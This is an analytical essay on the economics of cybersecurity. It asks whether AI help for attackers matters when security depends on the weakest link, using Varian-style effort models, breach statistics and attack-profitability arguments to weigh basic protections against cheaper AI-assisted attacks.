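# Does AI help for attackers matter when security depends on the weakest link?

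## How security adds up across many defenders

The economics of information security studies how people and organisations decide what to spend on protecting computer systems, and how those separate decisions combine. Some systems are only as safe as their worst-defended part, others are as safe as their best-defended part, and in others each defender's effort adds a little to the safety of the whole. This difference matters in practice now that AI models can find flaws in software and write the code to attack them, because the same help for attackers can do great damage to one kind of system and hardly any to another.

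A burglar who can walk into a house through an unlocked door gains nothing there from a better lockpick. This is the simplest reason to doubt that AI matters much when security depends on the weakest link. But better lockpicks are only one of the things AI might supply. It might also bring more burglars to the street, or let one burglar try every handle in an afternoon, and either would make the unlocked door a bigger problem.

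### What attackers gain from AI

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in how someone has set it up. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow. The software's maker publishes a fix, called a patch, which protects only those who install it. If attackers have an exploit before a patch exists, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

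Basic protections are prompt patching, a second login factor such as a code on a phone, management ports closed to the internet, and tested backups, all of which are well known and widely available. Patching does nothing against a zero-day, but the other measures may still help. A closed port can keep the attacker from reaching the flaw, and a good backup limits the damage.

Attack uplift is the help AI gives attackers. AI can make each attack cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed, or let people attack who previously lacked the skill. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar breakdown to calculate expected yearly loss from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. In that calculation, cheaper and faster attacks would mainly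 mean more attempts.

These forms of uplift have very different effects when targets are poorly defended. Suppose 100 attackers each try ten organisations a year, using a method that works nine times in ten, so they break in 900 times. A perfect tool could add at most 100 break-ins, whereas doubling the number of attackers without improving their tools would add 900. Speed matters when attackers need to act before someone else does. Those who have an exploit the day after a patch appears can use it on far more machines than those who need a month.

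Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI models of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of nine kinds of attack, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The estimates rest on expert judgement, much of it simulated by language models, and the team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. But if they are even roughly right, an argument about only the chance of success leaves out a good part of the uplift. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives reasons to expect lower costs and more attackers in particular. AI agents can be effective without being expert hackers, and automation makes it worthwhile to attack niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore because each took so much manual work.

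### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out rules for how people's efforts combine to produce a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what people contribute. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells Hirshleifer's counterexample, an invented low-lying island called Anarchia. Each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the sea floods everybody if the weakest dike breaks. A citizen gains nothing by building a dike stronger than the weakest one.

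Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. Under the total-effort rule, the builders all work on one wall, and security depends on the sum of their efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so security equals the lowest effort. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so security equals the highest effort.

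Total effort, best shot and weakest link all occur in computer networks. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, use file sharing to illustrate the first two. An attacker who wants to slow a download has to contend with the combined speed of all the machines supplying it, which makes security a matter of total effort. If the attacker wants to remove the file, the best-shot rule applies, because the file stays available as long as one machine still serves it. Their weakest-link example is an organisation's perimeter, where one bad password or infected computer often gives an attacker a foothold from which to attack everything else.

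Varian's model turns this into a calculation. Each defender *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, pays *cᵢ* for each unit of it, and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system holds. With two defenders, the expected payoff to each is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

Here F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, and P converts F into the probability that the system works. P rises with F, but each additional unit of F raises P by less than the one before.

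A defender working alone keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, which happens where v · P′ = c. The higher the ratio of value to cost, the later that point comes. What happens with two defenders depends on F:

- Under total effort only the sum counts, so the defender with the higher ratio supplies all of it. The sum is then already past the other defender's stopping point, and that defender contributes nothing. Economists call this free riding.
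- Under weakest link, effort beyond the other defender's has no effect, so each matches the other up to their own stopping point. Any shared level from zero up to the lower stopping point is an equilibrium, meaning that neither defender gains by changing alone. Varian takes the highest such level as the likely outcome, since both prefer it. The defender with the lowest ratio therefore sets it.
- Under best shot one defender does the work and the other free rides. In Varian's account the one who works is again the defender with the highest ratio.

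Suppose the chance that the system holds is P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is effort. A lone defender who values the system at v and pays c per unit of effort then stops when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. Take a bank with v = 100 and a small supplier with v = 10, both with c = 1. Under total effort or best shot, the bank does all the work and the chance of failure is 1%. Under weakest link, the chance of failure is 10%, because the supplier stops adding effort at that point and more effort by the bank on its own part doesn't reduce the risk.

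Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, which is true for the bank and supplier's original values but not in general. If the bank instead values safety at 12 and the supplier at 10, the bank can leave the work to the supplier and get a 90% chance of safety for free, which is worth 10.8 to it. Paying for its own preferred level, about 92%, would leave it with only 8.5. The less motivated party doing the work is therefore a second equilibrium. Grossklags and colleagues find a worse problem among identical defenders who all choose at the same moment. As long as protection is worth buying and cheaper than insuring against the loss, these defenders swing endlessly between everyone protecting and everyone leaving it to somebody else. A best-shot system can be very secure, but one of the defenders has to know that they are responsible for protecting it.

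How far do these outcomes fall short of what a single owner of both firms would choose? Under total effort, a joint owner of the original bank and supplier would aim for a failure rate of 0.9%, hardly different from the 1% they reach separately. Under weakest link the joint owner would aim for 1.8%, and separately they reach 10%. At first sight this contradicts Hirshleifer, who thought that voluntary effort falls short least under weakest link. The two results fit together once one asks how alike the defenders are. Varian shows that identical defenders under weakest link choose exactly what a joint owner would, however many of them there are. The large shortfall comes from tying a party with much to lose to one with little. (Varian also works out liability rules that would close the gap.)

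### What happens as the group grows

Suppose many defenders value the system equally, but some find it harder than others to put in effort. For example, one has a trained security team and another has a part-time administrator. Under total effort, the defender who finds effort easiest determines the outcome, while under weakest link it is the one who finds it hardest. Each new defender may find effort easier or harder than all the existing ones do, so adding defenders tends to make a total-effort system safer and a weakest-link system less safe.

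With the same P as before and a value of 1 for everyone, the chance of failure simply equals the cost of whichever defender decides the outcome. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, the average results are these:

| Number of defenders | Chance of failure, total effort | Chance of failure, weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 9 | 2% | 18% |
| 19 | 1% | 19% |

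Anderson and Moore apply this to software development in *The Economics of Information Security*. Whether a program is free of flaws can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing depends more on the sum of everyone's efforts. This implies that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

A larger group helps when its members' efforts add up on one shared thing, but it can hurt when security depends on their average effort. Varian models the first case, as when many people test the same program. Grossklags and colleagues model the second, where each of N defenders moves the common level of security by only one part in N. Protecting oneself then pays only if the expected loss is more than N times the cost of protection. A firm that expects to lose 10 and can protect itself for 1 may find that worthwhile in a group of nine, but not in a group of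 eleven.

The problems of weakest-link groups may be understated. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the rules on people in a laboratory. As theory predicts, free riding was lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. The results matched the theory closely when subjects moved in turn, and less closely when they chose at the same time. Cartwright and colleagues point out, however, that the encouraging result for weakest link held in groups of two, and fairly well in groups of three, but failed in larger groups.

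Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* brings together later experiments that show how badly coordination failed in large groups. In Weber's version of the game, players pick an effort from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents, and a player who picks 1 always earns 30 cents. In the experiments the paper collects, 86% of 37 pairs had settled on full effort by the fifth round. By then, all 14 groups of eight or more had at least one member choosing the minimum, which lowers the result for the whole group.

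Nobody in this game can free ride, the costs are the same for all, and everyone would prefer the high outcome. Players hold back because they are unsure what the others will do. That counts against Varian's assumption that defenders will find the best equilibrium, at least when there are more than a few. Small doubts about each member add up as the group grows. If each member independently has a 1% chance of neglecting their part, the chance of at least one lapse is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred.

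Laboratory subjects mostly cannot talk to one another, whereas companies can write contracts and audit their suppliers. Weber also found a partial remedy, which was to start with pairs and add a few newcomers at a time, each of whom had watched the earlier rounds. Some of these groups kept effort high as they grew to twelve members, but none of the groups that started at twelve did.

### Which rule applies, and where

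It is tempting to ask whether cybersecurity "is" a weakest-link problem. The answer changes with the part of the picture one looks at.

An attacker needs only one working route into a single organisation. For two independent routes A and B, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If an open management port lets attackers in 90% of the time and an attack on a well-kept web server works 5% of the time, the total chance of a break-in is 90.5%. An AI tool that raises the chance against the server from 5% to 50% raises the total only to 95%. If the port is closed, the same tool raises the total from 5% to 50%. The weakest-link rule is therefore an approximation, and a good one when one route is far easier than the rest.

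The calculation is different along a single route, where an attacker may have to pass several layers in turn, such as a mail filter, a second login factor and an internal network barrier. Since the attacker must pass them all, Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of passing each layer, given that the attacker has passed the one before. If the attacker gets through the filter half the time, the login factor 2% of the time and the network barrier half the time, the whole route works 0.5% of the time. If AI raises the chance of passing each of the two easy layers to 90%, the route still works only 1.6% of the time. If AI instead raises the chance of passing the login factor to 50%, the route works 12.5% of the time. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends mostly on the strongest layer, which is close to the best-shot rule, provided that no trick gets the attacker past several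 layers at once.

When a whole population faces mass attacks, security depends on something like total effort. An attacker who sprays the same exploit across the internet gains more when more machines lack the patch, so every organisation that installs it reduces the attacker's gains. But an attacker who wants any easy victims, for instance to send spam from their computers, may attack only the least protected. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game. Unlike in the weakest-link case, one organisation's poor security does not harm the others, who may even welcome it. Each organisation also has a reason to be slightly better protected than the worst, and in the basic version of the game the researchers find no stable level of protection at which organisations stop trying to outdo each other.

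Mixtures are also common. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, describes a family of rules between the sum and the minimum. Each rule ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce total effort, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces weakest link. Many company networks probably fall between these two cases, since their weak parts matter most but their stronger parts matter too.

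The rule can also change as defenders improve their security. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers exchanging messages. At first, the safety of the exchange depends on the less secure computer. Once both are well protected, the attacker may target the connections between them instead, and if there are many connections, the best-shot rule applies.

### An attacker who chooses

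That example depends on an attacker who looks at the defences and picks a target, but the basic models have no such attacker. In the Anarchia example, the threat is flooding by the sea, which involves no choice of target. Grossklags and colleagues fix the probability of attack from outside the model, and Varian adds only a short sketch of an adversary. Such models can represent AI as a higher probability of attack or a lower value for a given defensive effort, and show how the defenders respond. They cannot show attackers moving from a closed route to an open one, or giving up on a target.

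Other models include the choice of where to strike. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) recommends the Colonel Blotto game for security problems. In this game, two sides each divide a limited budget among several contests, and whichever side spends more on a contest wins it. How useful it is to guard one spot depends on where the opponent strikes. A defender who always divides the budget the same way is easy to exploit, so the best strategy usually involves some randomness.

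An attacker may also choose not to attack. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker and a defender race to find the same vulnerability, and the attacker gives up if the defender finds and repairs flaws fast enough. The required speed, measured as the defender's rate of discovery times its rate of repair, is inversely proportional to the attacker's cost of searching. If AI halves that cost, the required speed doubles.

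*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which concerns future mobile networks, comes closest to the lockpick puzzle. An attacker there can use the routes that already exist or pay a price K to develop a new one. The new route is worth buying only if

K < ν²(Θ_new² − Θ²) / 2c

where Θ is the yield of the existing routes, Θ_new the yield of the new one, ν the scale of what the attacker stands to gain and c the attacker's cost of effort. To see how it works, set ν²/2c to 100 and let the new route yield 1. If the existing routes already yield 0.9, the attacker will pay at most 19 for the new one. If the defenders harden them until they yield 0.3, the attacker will pay up to 91. A lockpick is worth little beside an open door and almost five times as much once somebody has locked it. But the price matters too. Should AI cut the cost of developing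 a new route from 50 to 15, the attacker would buy it even with the easy route still open.

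## The case for putting basic protections first

Attackers have little reason to look for new ways to break in while old ones still work, and professional intrusion investigators report that old ones usually do. Many of them conclude that the best defence against attackers with AI is to put in place the basic protections that organisations should already have.

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that the cyber abilities of leading AI models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They recommended the same basic protections that the government already recommended against ordinary attackers. "Attackers go where defences are weakest", they wrote, and most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords or missing backups.

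Attackers prefer the easiest way in, and in most organisations that is a known fault with a known remedy, such as a stolen password that still works or a server that missed an update. Greater skill gains them little there, so a defence that stops only strong attackers changes nothing while the fault remains. The next pound should therefore go on fixing the fault. A security engineer makes the same point in APNIC Blog's *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), arguing that a house with nine of its ten doors locked isn't 90% secure, because an intelligent burglar will use the tenth.

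Incident responders largely agree that basic protections should come first. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, traces the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) sums up its advice as "Refinement, not revolution".

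Others who expect AI to change a great deal give the same advice. In a joint statement to British financial firms, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said the cyber capabilities of current models exceed those of a skilled practitioner, and singled out firms that have underinvested in the fundamentals. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies expect the transformation within months, yet the actions they list in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) are familiar: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with unsupported software, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents.

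The case for putting basic protections first can rest on the claim that AI adds little because attackers already have easy ways in, or on the claim that AI helps attackers a lot but basic protections are still the best defense. These two claims need different evidence.

### How intruders get in

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The records came from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, and SecurityWeek gives two more figures from the same breakdown. The two reports' categories don't match exactly, but they are close enough to compare.

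| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen or misused login details | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another intruder already had | – | 10% |

Neither collection is a random sample, and both leave out breaches that nobody noticed. Mandiant sees the organisations that call it in, and its percentages count only the investigations in which it could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Verizon's team acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to reach it and that ransomware cases may be over-represented. In an appendix to its report, it also warns against reading these shares as risks. If 31% of known breaches began with an exploit, it doesn't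 follow that a particular firm has a 31% chance of suffering one.

Verizon's figures for different years aren't fully comparable. The share of breaches that began with abused login details fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not started counting live deception separately. That share also covers only the first step of each breach. Intruders abused login details at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other route Verizon compared.

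The top row of the table is the hardest to interpret because an exploited vulnerability may be either a flaw that the victim had ignored for years, which supports the case for basics, or a zero-day that nobody could have patched. Verizon's best evidence on this comes from the American cyber agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Nearly half of the 991 catalogued flaws with detectable attacks over the past year were attacked almost every day. About 80% of the flaws attacked that often dated from before 2024, so organisations had had roughly two years' notice.

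But according to the report's account of 2025, attackers used 29% of the catalogue's flaws before they were publicly disclosed. The two figures are compatible, since a flaw first exploited before disclosure can remain unpatched on some systems months after a fix is released. Both figures count flaws rather than break-ins, and one flaw in a popular product can account for hundreds of victims, so we can't tell from them what share of the 31% began with something the victim could have fixed in time.

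Verizon also looked at what attackers ask AI to do, using data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had taken action against 793 users for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. These users mostly sought help with common attack techniques. In the median case, 55 known malicious programs already used the same technique, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a technique used by at most one such program. Phishing made up 44% of the AI help with breaking into systems, but its share of breaches has barely changed in several years.

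This supports the claim that AI has so far mainly helped attackers do familiar things. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because a constant share of breaches can still mean a rising number of them. The evidence also covers only those users of one company's models whom the company caught. Nearly all of the data predate the models that alarmed the British ministers in April 2026, and Verizon's team wrote that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

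### Who goes without the basics

The best figures on ordinary organisations come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from DSIT, the British government's science and technology department. Interviewers questioned a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025.

Most businesses had up-to-date malware protection (81%), firewalls (74%) and cloud backups (74%). But only 47% used any second login factor, and only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. DSIT also checked the answers against Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that requires controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and patching. Only 24% of businesses had controls in all five.

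Basic protections were much more common among large businesses, 90% of which required a second login factor and 70% of which had controls in all five areas. The overall averages mostly describe very small firms, where the owner or chief executive is often responsible for cyber security.

These answers probably overstate how well protected the firms are. A business that uses a second factor on only one application can still answer yes to a question about "any" use, and a firm with a 14-day patching policy may not always meet it. Under the weakest-link rule, these gaps matter more than the averages, since an attacker needs only one account that somebody forgot to protect.

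Technical data confirm that such gaps are common. In one set of cloud systems that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on rented computing infrastructure with the second factor switched off. On Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a well-publicised wave of thefts, the figure was 14%. Verizon's team believes most Snowflake customers had learned from the thefts. If so, organisations can fix this fault, but many do so only after seeing someone harmed by it.

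Patching seems to have got worse. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that were listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The typical organisation also had more of these flaws to fix, 16 instead of 11.

### How much the basics help

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that a second login factor can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Microsoft sells login systems and sees an enormous number of attacks on them. But the figure is a percentage of attempts, and most attempts are crude. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* quotes the company as putting password attacks at more than 97% of the total. Stopping 99% of such attempts is worthwhile, but it may prevent far fewer than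 99% of break-ins.

Verizon's data suggest that a second login factor could have prevented at most roughly 39% of the breaches, the share in which intruders abused login details at any stage. The true figure must be lower, because some of those intruders would have found another way in. Mandiant reports that live deception frequently gets past ordinary second factors, for instance when a caller persuades the help desk to reset one. A hardware key that the user has to touch is harder to get around, because nobody can read it out over the phone.

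Evidence for whole packages of basic measures looks stronger, but it has limits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2024) reports that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, one such package, are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Claims are a better measure than blocked attempts because a claim usually means that something went wrong. However, the figure leaves out organisations without insurance and losses too small to claim for. Organisations that choose to apply for certification are also probably more careful in other ways.

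DSIT's survey shows how badly differences between firms can distort comparisons. Large businesses have the most protections and also report the most breaches or attacks, with 69% reporting one in a year against 42% of the smallest firms. Large firms also have more to steal, more staff to deceive and more people watching for trouble, which can raise that figure. Similar differences could make certification look more effective than it is, but they would have to be very large to explain the twelvefold gap on their own, so some of the benefit is probably real.

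The engineer on the APNIC Blog took another approach and worked backwards from about 70 known breaches. An AI system gathered public accounts of each one and wrote an analysis of its cause, and AI models then judged which controls would have prevented it. Three controls would have been enough for over 65% of the breaches:

- hardware keys as a second login factor
- a rule that internal systems may contact only approved internet addresses, which stops an intruder's code from downloading the rest of its tools
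- a rule that computers may run only approved programs.

This is suggestive, but the sample is mostly famous cases, and the engineer found that public accounts rarely describe a victim's internal systems in detail. The method also assumes that a blocked intruder gives up, which is odd to combine with the ten doors, since the intruder could try another one.

The result is also hard to use as an argument for easy basic protections, because only the hardware key resembles those on the usual list. The engineer describes the rule on internet addresses as easy to adopt when a company builds its systems, but slow and risky to add later, because someone has to find every connection that each existing service needs. A connection used once a month is easy to miss, and blocking it may break something important.

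The evidence for patching promptly is more indirect. The old flaws in CISA's catalogue show that patching would have closed many routes that attackers constantly target, but not how many fewer breaches prompt patchers suffer than slow ones. Whether anyone can patch fast enough to stop exploits that AI writes within hours is a separate question.

This is decent evidence that basic protections work and that many organisations lack them. But it comes from comparisons between organisations that differ in many ways, and Verizon's team acknowledges that its data can establish only correlation. The evidence also doesn't settle whether a stronger attacker gains little from a weak defender.

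### A stronger attacker and a weaker defender

A small extension of Varian's model helps with that. The extension is new here and does not appear in Varian's paper. In the earlier example of the bank and the supplier, the chance that the system holds was 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the defender's effort. Attack uplift can enter as a number *a* that dilutes this effort:

P(x) = 1 − e^(−x/a)

With *a* = 1, nothing has changed. With *a* = 2, a defender needs twice the effort to be equally safe.

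As before, the defender adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. That now happens where (v/a) · e^(−x/a) = c. Since e^(−x/a) is the chance of failure, rearranging gives

chance of failure = a · c/v

with a maximum of 1. Once a · c/v reaches 1, even the first unit of effort costs more than it is worth, and the defender gives up.

Under weakest link, the outcome depends on the cost-to-value ratio c/v of the worst-motivated defender, assuming that the group reaches its best equilibrium, while under total effort it depends on the best-motivated defender's ratio. If the ratios in a group run from 0.02 to 0.4, the one that matters is 0.4 under weakest link and 0.02 under total effort.

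| Uplift *a* | Failure, weakest link | Effort of worst-motivated defender | Failure, total effort | Effort of best-motivated defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.92 | 2% | 3.91 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.45 | 4% | 6.44 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 0 | 5% | 7.49 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 10% | 11.51 |

Doubling the uplift doubles the chance of failure under both rules, but this adds 40 failures in every 100 under the weakest-link rule and only two under the total-effort rule. That is nearly the opposite of what the simple argument implies.

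Part of the reason is how the defenders react. When *a* doubles, the worst-motivated defender halves their effort because protection has become less worthwhile, and the chance of failure rises from 40% to 80%. If they had kept up the same effort, it would have risen to 63%. Everyone else in the weakest-link group then cuts back too, since effort above the minimum is wasted. Under total effort, the best-motivated defender has so much to lose that they work about two-thirds harder, and the chance of failure rises only from 2% to 4%. Without that extra work, it would have risen to 14%.

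When security depends on the weakest link, AI help for attackers stops mattering only once the weakest defender has given up, which happens at *a* = 2.5 in this example. After that, failure is already certain, so better attackers change nothing. The simple argument that this help is irrelevant therefore fails when the weakest defender is bad at defence but hasn't given up.

Judging by DSIT's survey, most businesses have not given up on security, since four in five keep their malware protection up to date. But many have little reason to do much. When businesses put a cost on their most disruptive breach of the year, the median answer was £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. A firm in that position has a high c/v, even if its failure would be expensive for others. Verizon found that third parties such as suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before, so other people's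 weak defences matter to many firms.

The model gives each defender a single level of effort, which is too simple. A firm may guard most of its systems well and forget one server. The simple argument is correct for that server, where effort is zero, but not for one that somebody patches every few months, where a faster or more skilled attacker can succeed when others would fail. The exponential form is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to solve, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously. The model also leaves out the number of attackers.

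### Not new, but urgent

Those who favour putting basic protections first have a good case even if AI help for attackers matters. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say their recommended actions are "not new, but are now urgent", a phrase that has a precise meaning in the model.

Suppose better tools or free help cut the worst ratio in the group from 0.4 to 0.2, and nobody else's remains above 0.2. Without uplift, the chance of failure falls from 40% to 20%. If attackers are twice as strong (*a* = 2), it falls from 80% to 40%, so the same improvement prevents twice as many failures. On this view, AI is a reason to spend more on old measures such as patching, and the people who warn most strongly about AI can consistently recommend them.

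Keeping capable models away from attackers would also cut the chance of failure from 80% to 40% if it brought *a* back from 2 to 1, so that reduction alone doesn't put the basics ahead of AI-specific defences. The choice depends on which costs less. Kendall and Jarvis say that for most businesses certification "is neither expensive nor difficult". But a large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines run on old software that would not comply, and such a firm may have to replace the machines to put the basics in place.

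Basic protections other than patching can still help against zero-days. Limiting each user's access, for example, reduces what an intruder can reach. The Five Eyes agencies expect AI to find new zero-days and advise leaders to assume that breaches will occur. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* recommends effective controls, including ways to detect and contain an intruder, as the best line of defence while new flaws keep appearing.

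The standard for basic protection may have to rise, though. Backups used to be a sound defence against ransomware, but Mandiant now finds that attackers look for them and delete them before making demands. The firm therefore recommends backups that are offline or can't be altered, with a separate environment for restoring them. Patching is getting harder too. Computer Weekly reported that Whitehouse of the NCSC told organisations of every size to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". In the model, this would raise *c* while AI raises *a*. The number of catalogued flaws that a typical organisation had to deal with grew by about 45% in 2025. If a similar increase raised the cost of protection in proportion, a doubling of uplift would be enough to make the weakest defender in the example give up.

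Once protection is no longer worth its cost to a defender, modest help achieves nothing. With *a* = 5, cutting the worst ratio from 0.4 to 0.2 leaves the chance of failure at 100%, because protection still isn't worth its cost to that defender. Somebody else then has to provide the protection or require it, which is one argument for mandatory minimums. Encouraging businesses to protect themselves has had poor results even without such large uplift. The share of British businesses with controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas fell from 29% in the 2020/2021 survey, as cited by DSIT, to 24% in the latest one.

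## The case that cheap attacks will reach organisations once left alone

Many organisations without basic protections get through most years unharmed, and so do most people who reuse passwords or put off updates. If an attacker needs only one route, as the weakest-link rule holds, and almost everybody leaves one open, there should be far more victims than there are. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argue that attackers have to make a profit, and most weak targets aren't worth the cost of finding and attacking them.

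If the cost of attacks has protected weak organisations, cheaper attacks will expose them. AI help for attackers would then matter because these organisations lack basic protections, whereas the opposing argument is that attackers have no use for AI help when missing protections already give them an easy way in.

### Why most weak targets escape harm

About two billion people used the internet when Florêncio and Herley wrote. They cite estimates that a fifth of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year. There can't be a separate attacker studying each user to find their weakest point, so an attacker tries one method on a great many people and keeps using it only if it is profitable on average.

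Slightly simplified, their condition for a profitable attack is

(1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ > C(N)

Here N is the number of people attacked and C(N) is the cost of attacking them all. The chance that person *i* falls for the method is pᵢ, the attacker's gain from that person is Gᵢ, and s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft. Each person's effort lowers their own pᵢ, so the attacker's income depends on everyone's efforts. An attacker who wants one particular person's account faces a weakest-link defence. When the attacker targets millions, the defence is closer to total effort, though not a pure sum, because extra effort by people who are already safe changes nothing. The bank's fraud checks add a best-shot element, since any one of them can stop the transfer.

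Their best example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than those accounts are worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in 1,000 has such a password, each account yields $500, and finding a dog's name costs $1. The attacker then spends $1,000 to gain $500. People with bad passwords are safe because the other 999 chose something else. If software finds the names for a cent each, a success costs $10, and the same passwords become dangerous.

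Florêncio and Herley modelled consumers and attackers motivated by money. They left out spies, people with a grudge and anyone who is after one particular victim. Companies usually have more to steal than consumers do, so they can be worth closer attention from attackers. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning probably applies to a small firm with an ordinary bank balance, but not to a defence ministry.

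Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, from targeted ones, which take work on each target. Spam is scalable, while researching a finance director and writing them a convincing message is not. The slides in Roitzsch's *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010) describe a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for an hour's work at the minimum wage on each of only 386 targets. Targeted attackers therefore need victims worth far more than average. Herley argues that they can find such victims only if value is visible from outside and concentrated in a few people.

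AI narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If a model did the hour's work for seven cents, an attacker could reach 40,000 targets for $2,800, a hundred times as many as before but still only about 0.01% of the 350 million. Attackers will have to choose among targets as long as each one costs them money.

### How cheaper attacks change the choice of targets

Attackers have difficulty choosing targets because they can't see in advance which ones will be profitable. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* compares the problem to medical screening. A target is viable if attacking it would yield a profit, so the attack must work and the attacker must be able to get money out of it. The attacker looks at visible signs, such as a firm's size, industry or exposed software, and attacks the firms that look viable.

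Let d be the share of viable targets in a population of N. The true-positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets that the attacker attacks, and the false-positive rate, fp, is the share of all the others. The attacker then attacks d · tp · N viable targets and (1 − d) · fp · N others. If T is the break-even success rate, meaning the share of attacks that must succeed to cover the costs, the campaign pays only if

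d · tp / (d · tp + (1 − d) · fp) ≥ T

When d and T are both small, this is very nearly

tp / fp ≥ T / d

In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 is viable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, so T/d is 500 and the attacker needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. Herley puts the same ratio for mammograms at about 14.5, after decades of research and millions of cases.

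We can use this condition to work out the effect of cheaper attacks. The example below is new, but it takes d and T from Herley and its way of scoring targets from Herley (2012), *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* In the example, 1,000 of ten million small firms are viable. Attackers score every firm on what they can see. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and viable firms score two points higher on average. Attackers go after every firm above a cutoff, which they set as low as they can without losing money. A success brings in $10,000, so attacks that cost $500 each must succeed one time in 20 to break even. AI then cuts the cost to $50 per attack.

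| Cost per attack | T | T/d | Share of viable firms attacked | Viable firms attacked | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1/20 | 500 | 4% | 36 | 750 |
| $50 | 1/200 | 50 | 31% | 307 | 62,000 |

Cheaper attacks let attackers act on much weaker signs that a target will be profitable. The number of profitable victims rises almost ninefold, while the number of attacks rises more than eightyfold. Nearly all the additional attacks earn nothing, but they may harm the firms they hit. A company that refuses to pay after attackers lock its files may still lose weeks of work.

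The percentages depend on the assumptions. An attacker maximising profit would stop well before the break-even point, because the last attacks before it cost more than they bring in. With the same scores, the share of firms that are viable targets for this attacker would rise from about 2% to 17%. Competition among many attackers could push the total closer to the figures in the table.

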